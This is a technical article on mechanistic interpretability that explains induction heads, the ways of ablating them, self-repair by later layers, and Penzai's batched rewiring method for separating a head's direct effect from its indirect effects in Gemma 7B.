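# Tracing how an induction head affects a transformer's output by batched rewiring

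## What an induction head does and the four ways its output can be used

An induction head is a part of a transformer language model that helps the model continue repeated text. When a passage contains the sequence A B and later A again, the head raises the probability that the model gives to B as the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described induction heads in very small transformers, and researchers have since found heads with the same behaviour in much larger ones. Because induction heads are among the better understood parts of these models, they are convenient for testing new tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs to produce its output.

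An experimenter can know that a head raises the probability of B without knowing how, because any later layer can use, alter or cancel the head's output. Batched rewiring is a method for telling these cases apart. The experimenter runs several altered versions of the model side by side in one pass and chooses which version supplies each layer's input. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024) works through such an analysis of an open-weights model from Google. It is a notebook that accompanies Penzai, a software library for inspecting and editing neural networks.

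### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Gemma's tokenizer, for example, makes every digit its own token. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

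Each transformer block has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Gemma 7B has 28 blocks with 16 attention heads each, or 448 heads in all. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. The MLP layer in the same block is the first layer that can use their outputs.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. From the stream at each position $i$ a head computes three shorter vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Leaving out a constant scale factor,

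$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. The vector $h_i$ is the head's output, a weighted mixture of the values passed through an output matrix $W_O$, and the head adds it to the stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two halves: the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what the head moves. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found an example of this split in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because its queries and keys match on the shared vowel sound. It then copies the line break, just as a head that matched only identical words would.

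An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other positions. Because it is nonlinear, its response to one component of the residual stream can depend on the other components at that position.

After the last block, the model normalises the final vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size (it also does this before each layer reads the stream). It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a token's probability depends only on the differences between its logit and the others.

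### How the head finds the token to copy

Penzai's notebook gives Gemma a random string of twenty digits, 01976954310149754605, followed by the same string again. The digit 3 occurs only once in the string, and a 1 comes after it. When the model reaches the 3 in the second copy, it has seen the pattern A B … A, with 3 as A and 1 as B, so the right next token is 1.

A single head would have difficulty here. It could match the second 3 with the first 3, but the digit it needs is one place later, where the stream initially holds no information about the preceding 3. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) says the mechanism needs two attention layers because of this lack of shared information. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies information from there. The stream at the 1 right after the first 3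 now also carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by 3". The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from the stream containing these marks. At the second 3, its query matches the mark, so nearly all the attention weight falls on the 1. The head then copies the identity of that 1 to the position of the second 3, making 1 a more likely prediction. In the doubled string, the head attends nineteen tokens back, one short of a full repetition. When there is nothing to match, such heads usually attend to the first token of the text and contribute little.

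Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the first head's output enters the second through its keys. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough, describes another construction, in which the earlier head alters the query instead. This construction requires the model to move information about positions and calculate with it, and it seems to form less easily. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks rather than write from left to right, queries and keys both depend on an earlier head. The query needs the earlier head's output because the position to fill holds no visible token from which to build a useful query.

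The digit 3 is also an easy case. The digit 6 is harder because it occurs twice in the string, once before a 9 and once before a 0, so matching on one token alone doesn't determine which successor to predict. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, examined what the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, do when there are several candidates. Some favor the most recent successor, others favor the first, and some use the tokens before the repeated one. *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains that the two-head circuit is the minimal way to build an induction head. Even in two-layer models, the heads use more paths than the minimal circuit contains, and the function of the extra paths is unclear.

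*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, partly because weights are much harder to analyse in large models. A head counts if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In practice, heads show both properties to varying degrees. The definition does not specify how the head finds its target or what later layers do with its output.

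There is good evidence that these outputs matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but lost most of its ability. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm. But setting an output to zero cuts every route by which it could reach the logits, so the experiment doesn't show which routes were responsible for the effect.

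### Four uses of one output

At the second 3, the induction head has added to the residual stream a vector that roughly represents "1". Penzai's notebook examines whether such a vector moves the residual stream directly towards the correct token, changes where later heads attend, holds information for later heads to copy, or is used by later MLP layers. The digit string can illustrate each possibility, but the later heads and layers in these illustrations are invented and are not findings about Gemma.

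The simplest use, called the direct path, needs no other layer. If the vector points in the direction that the unembedding matrix associates with the token 1, it raises the logit of 1 when it reaches the end of the stream. The size of this increase has to be measured, and it may not be enough to make 1 the top prediction. *Induction in Both Directions* found from the weights that the direct contribution of one representative head in a masked diffusion model ranked the copied token first for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary.

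Suppose a head in the next block attends from the current position to earlier copies of whatever digit the stream holds there. At the second 3, its query would match only other 3s without the induction head, but once the induction head adds "1" to the stream, the query also matches 1s, and part of the head's attention moves to them. This is a routing path, because the induction head has changed another head's attention pattern. A routing path can also run through keys, when a later position attends back to the second 3 because of what the induction head wrote there. Penzai's notebook treats routing as somewhat unlikely in advance, since the induction heads have already moved the information to where the model needs it.

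A later head may also attend exactly where it would have attended anyway and move the induction head's output vector from there. A head that attends mostly to its own position would pick up the "1" at the second 3 and could write it back more strongly. In this sense the induction head stores information that the later head reads through a value path. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition. They note that with both attention patterns held fixed, the two heads behave like a single one, which they call a virtual attention head. It moves information according to the product $A^{2}A^{1}$, where $A^{1}$ and $A^{2}$ are the patterns of the earlier and the later head. Such pairs contributed little in the two-layer model they studied, but they suspected that larger models would use them more, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

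The remaining use is the MLP path. An MLP layer could add to the logit of "1" when the residual stream holds both the copied "1" and some sign that the text is repeating itself, and do nothing without that sign.

A head's output can be used in more than one of these ways. The vector stays in the residual stream, which every later layer reads, so some layers may amplify the push towards 1 while others weaken it.

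### Why the paths have to be grouped

The idea of treating a transformer as a collection of paths comes, in this form, from Elhage and colleagues. Write $E$ for the embedding, $U$ for the unembedding and $H_1$, $H_2$ for the combined heads of two attention layers, and leave out normalisation and MLP layers. Each attention layer passes the stream on unchanged and adds its own output to it, so it acts as $1 + H$. Multiplying out the whole model gives

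$$U(1+H_2)(1+H_1)E \;=\; UE + UH_1E + UH_2E + UH_2H_1E .$$

Each term on the right is one path from the input tokens to the logits. The first skips both layers, the next two go through one layer each, and the last goes through both and contains the virtual heads. The equation treats the attention patterns as fixed because a head's output is a linear function of its input only when they are. If earlier heads can change the patterns of later ones, the attention scores must be expanded separately. MLP layers also break the exact sum, because their response to two inputs together is not the sum of their responses to each. In a full model, information still travels along these paths, but their separate effects need not sum to the total effect.

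The number of paths doubles with every layer that a path can either enter or skip. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) describes networks with skip connections as collections of many paths of different lengths, and *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) counts $2^n$ paths for $n$ residual blocks.

Gemma 7B has 28 blocks, numbered from 0. An induction head in block 21 is followed by six attention layers, in blocks 22 to 27, and seven MLP layers, in blocks 21 to 27. A path can go through or skip each of these 13 layers, so there are $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ paths from the head to the logits. Only one is direct, while 13 pass through a single later layer, 78 through two, and 3,432 through six or seven.

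An attention layer, however, has three inputs, and the second and third questions depend on telling them apart. A path can skip the layer or enter it through its queries, keys or values, which makes four possibilities instead of two. The number of paths rises to $4^6 \times 2^7 = 524{,}288$. This count still treats each attention layer as one unit and ignores the token positions through which a path may run. Counting the 16 heads of each layer separately, even without distinguishing their inputs, gives $17^6 \times 2^7$, or about 3.1 billion.

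There are too many routes to test one at a time, so an experiment has to open or close them in groups. The routes can be grouped by the four uses, with a fixed rule for routes that combine uses. A route that runs through a later head's values and then through an MLP layer counts as an MLP path. The 524,288 routes then divide as follows.

| Group | What the route passes through after the head | Routes |
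|---|---|---|
| Direct path | no other layer | 1 |
| Value paths | later attention layers, through their values only | 63 |
| Routing paths | later attention layers, at least once through queries or keys, and no MLP layer | 4,032 |
| MLP paths | at least one later MLP layer, with or without attention layers | 520,192 |

The number of paths in a group does not indicate how large the group's effect is, and the one direct path may well outweigh thousands of long ones. But the groups are very uneven. A measured "MLP effect" covers more than 99 per cent of the routes in this count, including many that also pass through attention layers. The coarsest division, between the direct path and all the others, is the easiest to build, and Penzai's notebook starts there by keeping two copies of the residual stream.

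### What attention patterns leave open

Attention patterns are easy to extract and plot, and an induction head is easy to spot as a stripe that runs nineteen tokens back through the second copy of the digit string. But the pattern can't show how the head's output is used, because the head computes its pattern before it produces its output. Two heads with identical stripes could affect the logits through entirely different routes.

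The attention pattern does not fully describe even the head itself, because it omits the values. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend by default to a token whose value vector is small, so a large attention weight adds almost nothing to the head's output. They therefore plotted patterns weighted by the length of the value vectors. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that strengthened them, reports that a score based on prefix matching alone was worse at identifying those examples than a measure that also included what the head writes.

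The attention patterns of later heads are not enough to show how the induction head's output is used. A value path leaves them unchanged by definition, and an MLP layer has no attention pattern. Only a routing path would alter them, and a single run of the model doesn't show what the pattern would have been without the induction head. A pattern also doesn't show what caused it. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. It did so because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, taken from the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and the later head responds to a country that does not fit its surroundings. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They had to change the input and trace what the earlier head had written to establish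 that this was routing.

Adding the copying score of Olsson and colleagues to the pattern helps less than one would expect. *some common confusion about induction heads* takes its example from a well-known analysis of how a language model picks the right one of two names to end a sentence. Four heads in that circuit rank in the top tenth on both prefix matching and copying, so all four are induction heads by the behavioural definition. They look alike on random tokens, but on ordinary sentences two of them act as what the analysis calls name movers, while the output of the other two reaches the name movers through another set of heads.

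Intervention separates such cases. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* uses it to answer a related question, whether a head copies a single token or the representation of a whole word. The test inserts the head's output into a run on a different text. If only the next copied token becomes more likely, the head is copying in some form. If the token after that also becomes more likely, the head probably carries the whole word.

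## Finding the heads and choosing how to knock them out

To trace where an induction head's output goes, an experimenter has to find the head and decide what counts as removing it. The Penzai paper does both on the doubled digit string. It uses digits because Gemma was trained on natural text and does poorly on tokens drawn at random from its whole vocabulary, whereas strings of digits probably occurred in its training data. The input is 41 tokens long, including the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that opens every text.

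In the first copy of the string, the model gives the correct next digit a probability of about 5 to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten digits. Four digits into the second copy, the probability is 80 to 100 per cent.

### Scoring the heads

To see which heads could be responsible, the authors insert a recording layer after the softmax in every attention layer and run the model once. This gives them the attention patterns of all 448 heads. BOS sits at position 0, the first copy at positions 1 to 20 and the second at positions 21 to 40. An induction head at position $t+20$ should attend to position $t+1$, nineteen tokens back, so each head's score is its average attention weight on that token:

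$$s = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20} A_{t+20,\;t+1}.$$

A head that always put its full attention weight on the expected token would score 1. The ten heads with the highest scores are kept. Roughly the first six attend sharply to the token to be copied, and the rest attend more diffusely. The score measures prefix matching but not copying, the other half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head.

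The positions of the heads are specific to this model. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024) runs the same digit string through the smaller Gemma model, whose induction heads are in different places.

The patterns also suggest that the heads respond to at least two matching digits, not just to the current one. Many of the candidates attend weakly to earlier digits at three places in the first copy, long before the whole string repeats. Single digits recur often in that copy, but only three pairs of neighbouring digits (01, 97 and 54) occur twice. The three places are exactly where these pairs end for the second time.

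Matching on pairs may also help explain why most of the heads begin to attend to the expected token only one or two digits into the second copy. The authors conjecture that some circuit holds the heads back because the string has already contained short repetitions that did not continue. But matching on pairs would cause some delay by itself. At the first digit of the second copy, the latest pair is 50, which has not occurred before. At the next digit, the pair is 01, which has occurred twice with different successors. The third digit completes 19, which has only one earlier occurrence. The notebook includes no test of either explanation.

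### What to put in a head's place

Later layers expect some vector from every head, so an experimenter who removes a head must put something in its place. The Penzai authors considered setting the attention weights to zero but worried that this would give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. Instead they used the fact that their candidate heads attend mostly to BOS when there is nothing to copy. Their knock-out changes the attention pattern $A$ right after the softmax:

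$$A' = B + m\,(A - B),$$

where $B$ puts all the weight on BOS. With $m = 1$ the head works normally, with $m = 0$ it attends only to BOS, and values in between blend the two patterns.

In Gemma, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. BOS comes first, so it attends only to itself, and its value vector is the same for every text. A knocked-out head therefore adds the same vector, $W_O v_{\text{BOS}}$, at every position. This vector carries no information about the digits, and later layers often receive something close to it in normal use. But a previous-token head rarely attends to BOS, so the same replacement could differ a lot from what later layers usually receive from it.

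Researchers more often replace the head's output directly. The table sets the common choices beside the BOS knock-out.

| Knock-out | What later layers receive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention forced to BOS | The head's fixed output for BOS | The vector is unfamiliar if the head seldom attends to BOS |
| Zero ablation | Nothing | Later layers also lose any constant part of the output on which they rely |
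| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many texts | The average may resemble no output that the head ever produces |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another text | The output carries information about the wrong text |
| Optimal ablation | The constant vector that does the least damage | The experimenter must fit a new constant for each head and task |
| Uniform attention | An even mixture of the values up to that position | The mixture still reflects which tokens have occurred |

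*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the uniform version to test how models recover from corrupted input. The uniform version removes every preference a head has among earlier tokens. On the digit string, though, the even mixture, unlike the BOS vector, would still depend on how often each digit had appeared.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that a replacement can do: "deletion", the loss of information the head supplied, and "spoofing", the addition of information that is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the residual stream. Suppose an induction head's output represents "1" and resample ablation replaces it with an output representing "7". The model loses support for 1 and gains support for 7, so the measured drop combines both effects.

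An experimenter who wants to know how much a head contributes is usually after deletion alone. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant $a^*$ that keeps the altered model's predictions as close as possible to those of the full model $M$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x;a)$ is the model's prediction on text $x$ when $a$ replaces the component's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it departs from the original prediction. They prove that no replacement independent of the text can do less damage on average, so they attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation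 and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the model's reaction to the replacement.

Li and Janson did not test the BOS knock-out, but their proof covers it because the knock-out inserts a constant. The damage it causes is therefore at least as great as the damage from optimal ablation of the same head. The Penzai notebook doesn't measure the difference in Gemma. The BOS knock-out has the practical advantage of needing no training and no other texts.

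### What the model loses without the ten heads

When the authors knock out all ten candidates, the model largely loses its ability to continue the repeated string. They then run the intact and the altered model on other inputs:

- four more random strings of twenty digits, each given twice;
- six unrelated words, repeated five times;
- a list of countries with their capitals;
- an alarm message about a fallen palace gate, which repeats its own sentences;
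- the opening digits of pi, which Gemma has probably memorised.

The knock-out lowers accuracy on number sequences and, to a lesser extent, on the repeated words. It has very little effect on the sentences.

The new digit strings are a useful check because the authors selected the heads on a different string. The results on sentences show that the knock-out doesn't simply wreck the model. This partly makes up for the fact that the authors don't knock out ten other heads as a control at this stage. The contrast between digits and language is worth following up, but one text of each non-numerical kind is too few to measure it.

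The alarm message is the most surprising case because it contains whole clauses that the model could copy word for word, yet the ten heads with the strongest induction patterns matter little there. The paper suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for such text. Other heads with lower scores could do the copying, or the model could rely on its general knowledge of the language. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

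### Four heads that can replace one another

The ten heads may not all be necessary. Knocking out each one separately could show which are, but the paper first uses a faster approximation based on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many interventions at once. Every head gets its own mask value $m$, and the paper computes how the average log-probability of the correct digits would change if that value changed slightly.

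In the intact model, the gradients for the induction heads are small, so weakening any one of them slightly would do almost nothing. Some of the gradients are large once all ten heads are removed. Restoring a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of block 21 head 2 then raises the average log-probability by about $1.75\,\varepsilon$. The notebook's code adds up the log-probabilities of only the last 18 predictions but divides by 40, so the slope is about 3.9 per counted digit.

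A slope that steep cannot continue until the head is fully restored. If the altered model were guessing among ten digits, the log-probability of the right one would be about $-2.3$, and it could rise by at most 2.3 before reaching certainty. The gradient helps show which heads to test, but it can't measure the size of their full effect.

By trying different masks, the authors found that knocking out four heads is enough to stop the model from solving the task:

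- block 20, head 13;
- block 21, head 1;
- block 21, head 2;
- block 21, head 5.

Restoring any one of these four heads lets the model copy again. The same four have the largest gradients when all ten are knocked out. They rank first, sixth, fourth and fifth by attention score, which leaves out the second and third. The score helped find candidates but was a poor guide to which of them the model needs.

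The model can copy with any one of the four heads, even when the other three are removed, so an experimenter who tested the heads one at a time would probably have dismissed all of them. Other combinations, including some with heads outside the ten, might also be critical.

The authors conjecture that the four heads compensate for one another. Part of the contrast between the gradients could have a simpler cause. If $z_c$ is the logit of the correct token and $p_c$ its probability, then

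$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c.$$

When the model is 95 per cent sure of the right digit, the log-probability rises at a rate of only 0.05 per unit of that digit's logit. At 10 per cent the rate is 0.9, eighteen times as high. A head could therefore have the same effect on the logit in both models and still have a far smaller gradient in the intact one. To rule this out, an experimenter can measure the difference between the logits of the right digit and its competitors, which does not level off as the model becomes certain.

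The positions of the heads limit the explanations further. Three of the four are in block 21 and run in parallel, so removing one can't change the outputs of the other two, though removing the head in block 20 could change all three. The heads in block 21 can replace one another only because their outputs overlap, because one head's output is already enough, or because later layers adjust.

### How later layers make up for a missing part

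McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such adjustments in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They compared an attention layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top prediction. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit along the direct path. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace that output and let all later layers recompute.

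Across 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most layers, although removal would be expected to also disturb the later layers that depend on it. In the worked examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top prediction down, also pushed it down less. At middle depths, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

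Whole layers are large targets, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found it for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it ranged from almost nothing on one token to more than the original contribution on another. No single correction factor can therefore turn a knock-out result into the head's real contribution.

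#### Repair by rescaling

Some of this repair needs no response from any later head or MLP layer. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct logit as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the removal. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.25 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.255$, so it rises slightly although the model has lost a helpful head.

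The choice of knock-out also affects how often the residual stream shrinks. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the small model Pythia-160M on the tokens to which it contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the size of the stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 per cent and resample ablation on 90.66 per cent. Across heads in many layers, rescaling by the normalisation made up for an average of around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, which they treat as a rough figure. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation fixed at its original value.

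The share of the response that rescaling explains depends heavily on the intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined. They had replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not shrink the residual stream.

#### Backups or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda describe how a model can appear to repair itself without a dormant part switching on to replace the one that was removed. One component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. If an experimenter removes the earlier component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

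Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is what compensation generally is. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, a task on which one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. They changed the signal in those neurons by degrees, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to its opposite ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict. For 68 of 81 components the contribution followed a straight line,

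$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component that responded only to a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative slope, so they opposed the signal in proportion to its strength. If this is right, zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, which would make compensation look noisier than it is.

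The experiment covers one task and one answer position, but another study provides independent evidence of opposition in unaltered models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. Numbers were among the tokens with the most corrections. However, the effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, and the four critical heads in Gemma 7B are just past that point.

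Other results fit the idea of a backup better. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences with two names. Three heads contribute much of the signal for the right name, whose logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing these heads shrinks that gap by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the gap shrank by another 0.57. The backups were therefore responsible for part of the recovery, though they were already contributing before the removal. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same task, and seven followed their straight-line law, all with negative slopes.

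*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, while heads that suppress copying did so less, until they had almost stopped. Removing the retrieval heads' contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads did not produce the same backup response, so the backup heads were evidently reacting to more than the absence of one vector from their own inputs.

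#### Testing heads whose effects depend on others

Under either explanation, a small drop after a knock-out could mean that the head does little, or that its loss changed what other parts do. One sign of compensation is a total effect well below the direct effect. Another is that removing a group of heads together does much more damage than the sum of removing each one separately. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, removing the three main heads together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

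Gong and colleagues prove that more careful single-head tests on the intact model are not always enough. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and individual effects. The experimenter has to remove the main heads first. For a candidate $u$ and a set $S$ of main heads, their score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

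where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. The score picked out the known backups much better than the best method that used only the intact model: 0.941 against 0.665, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Holding normalisation fixed raised it to 0.983.

The gradients in Gemma follow the same logic. If $S$ contains three of the four critical heads, removing the fourth stops the model from copying, although removing it alone would do little. Since the Penzai mask value $m$ can be anything between 0 and 1, an experimenter could also weaken the heads gradually and see whether later layers respond in proportion or only after a threshold.

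It isn't yet clear how common this is among induction heads. Rushing and Nanda remark, without a systematic test, that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. Gong and colleagues included induction heads on repeated tokens among the mechanisms they tested. Across all the mechanisms, their score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. They also looked for backups to induction heads in eight other models. The heads their score chose reproduced the model's response to a knock-out better than random heads did in all eight models, but better than the next heads on the model's own list of induction heads in only five. Other high-scoring induction heads are therefore a sensible place to start looking for backups, as they were in Gemma.

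### Induction heads on natural text

The digit score, like the behavioural definition behind it, doesn't show how a head finds its target. *some common confusion about induction heads* warns against assuming that the head uses the two-head circuit found in very small models. A head deep in a large model may find its match using several earlier heads and more than one preceding token, as the three digit pairs suggest for Gemma.

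Random repeats also hide differences between heads. In natural text, a head can use grammar, meaning and topic to decide where to attend. Random sequences have none of these, and looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token is almost the only strategy that helps, so a head with a more complex role may fall back on induction. Olsson and colleagues found heads that score as induction heads on random tokens but attend to the matching words in another language when the same sentence appears in several languages. They do so even when the word order differs, so they can't be relying on a fixed offset.

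The score can also miss relevant heads. In a comment below the same essay, its author describes experiments on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text. Some heads with low induction scores depended strongly on the distant text. The comment gives no figures, and the function of those heads was unclear.

In Gemma, the four critical heads are necessary, as a group, for copying digits, but knocking out those four and six other candidates barely changed the repeated alarm message. An experimenter who wants to explain how Gemma copies prose would therefore have to search for heads again, using prose. A path analysis of the four heads likewise applies only to the digit task, and their outputs may take other routes when the text gives later layers more to use.

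## Separating the direct path from all indirect paths

The four critical heads in Gemma 7B could raise the correct digit's logit directly, or they could supply something that later layers turn into a prediction. Knocking out the heads removes both contributions. To separate them, an experimenter has to remove the heads' output from the sum that becomes the logits while still passing it to later layers, then restore it to the sum and withhold it from those layers. Penzai's notebook does this by giving the model two copies of the residual stream.

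### Two streams and two copies of each block

In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream carries each layer's output to later layers and accumulates the sum that the model converts into logits. The notebook uses a separate stream for each role. Layers read only from the indirect stream, while the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix read only from the direct stream. Both streams start from the same embedding.

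Every block also exists in two copies. Both copies read the indirect stream, but copy A writes its output back to the indirect stream and copy B writes to the direct stream. Write $x_\ell$ for the indirect stream after layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ for the direct stream. If $F_\ell$ is what the layer adds in copy A and $F'_\ell$ what it adds in copy B, then

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad y_\ell = y_{\ell-1} + F'_\ell(x_{\ell-1}).$$

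No layer takes $y$ as its input, so a change to the direct stream can't affect any layer. Suppose the experimenter knocks out the four heads in copy B only. After the last layer $L$, the direct stream is

$$y_L = x_L - \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \sum_{h}\,(o_h - b_h),$$

where $o_h$ is the normal output of head $h$ and $b_h$ is the fixed output it gives when it attends only to the BOS token. The later layers have all received the normal outputs and responded to them as usual. Only the direct path is closed.

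Knocking out the heads only in copy A has the opposite effect. The later layers then work without the heads' output, while the intact heads in copy B still add theirs to the sum that becomes the logits.

The notebook describes this construction as essentially the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues. In the model with two attention layers and fixed attention patterns, the logits are $UE + UH_1E + UH_2E + UH_2H_1E$. If copy B of the first layer adds nothing, the direct stream yields $UE + UH_2E + UH_2H_1E$, which lacks only $UH_1E$, the direct path from the first layer. Unlike the equation, the duplicated blocks run the real layers, so the method still works when attention patterns change and when MLP layers respond nonlinearly.

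Elhage and colleagues had also separated groups of paths experimentally. They ran a small attention-only model several times with its attention patterns frozen and replaced the heads' outputs with ones saved from the previous run. This limited how many heads a path could pass through. Batched rewiring keeps the different versions side by side in one batch instead of saving activations from one run for the next.

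### Worlds and the rewiring matrix

Copies A and B have the same weights, so one set of 28 blocks can serve as both. Neural network software can apply the same weights to many inputs at once, as a batch. The notebook feeds in the digit string twice and puts the two streams on an extra batch axis called "worlds". World 0 holds the indirect stream and world 1 holds the direct stream.

Entries in a batch normally have no influence on each other. Two changes to the model turn them into the two streams:

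- The knock-out mask gets a worlds axis, so a head can work normally in one world and attend only to BOS in the other.
- A rewiring step in front of every layer makes both worlds take their input from world 0.

*Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) explains why these changes take little code. Penzai represents a model as a data structure that lists the steps of its computation, and an experimenter can insert a new step into a copy of that structure. Its arrays have named axes, and an operation written for one axis applies automatically across all the others, so Gemma's layers can accept a worlds axis without being rewritten.

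Penzai's *RewireComputationPaths* documents the layer that does the rewiring. The experimenter lists the worlds in order and states, for each destination world, which source world it should read from. The layer turns these instructions into a matrix $M$ and computes

$$\tilde{x}_w = \sum_v M_{wv}\,x_v .$$

Each row of $M$ belongs to a destination and each column to a source. For the two-stream model,

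$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The notebook tests this matrix on a toy input with 123 in one world and 456 in the other. The output should be 123 in both worlds. With an identity matrix, each world would read from itself, as in an ordinary batch.

Penzai's *From* defines a single connection and gives its source a weight that can differ between heads. If a destination has several sources, the layer computes their weighted sum. A destination with no source receives zeros, which is useful for shutting off a layer's contribution. Separating the direct path from the indirect paths requires only weights of one and zero.

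The position of the rewiring layer matters as much as the matrix. Johnson's diagram of a Gemma block shows two residual wrappers, one for the attention layer and one for the MLP layer. Each wrapper computes its layer's output from the stream $x$ and adds that output to $x$. The notebook inserts a rewiring layer inside each wrapper, just before the normalisation that begins the attention or MLP layer's computation. In world 1, the wrapper therefore computes the layer's output from world 0's stream but adds it to world 1's. Gemma 7B has 28 blocks with two wrappers each, so it needs 56 rewiring layers.

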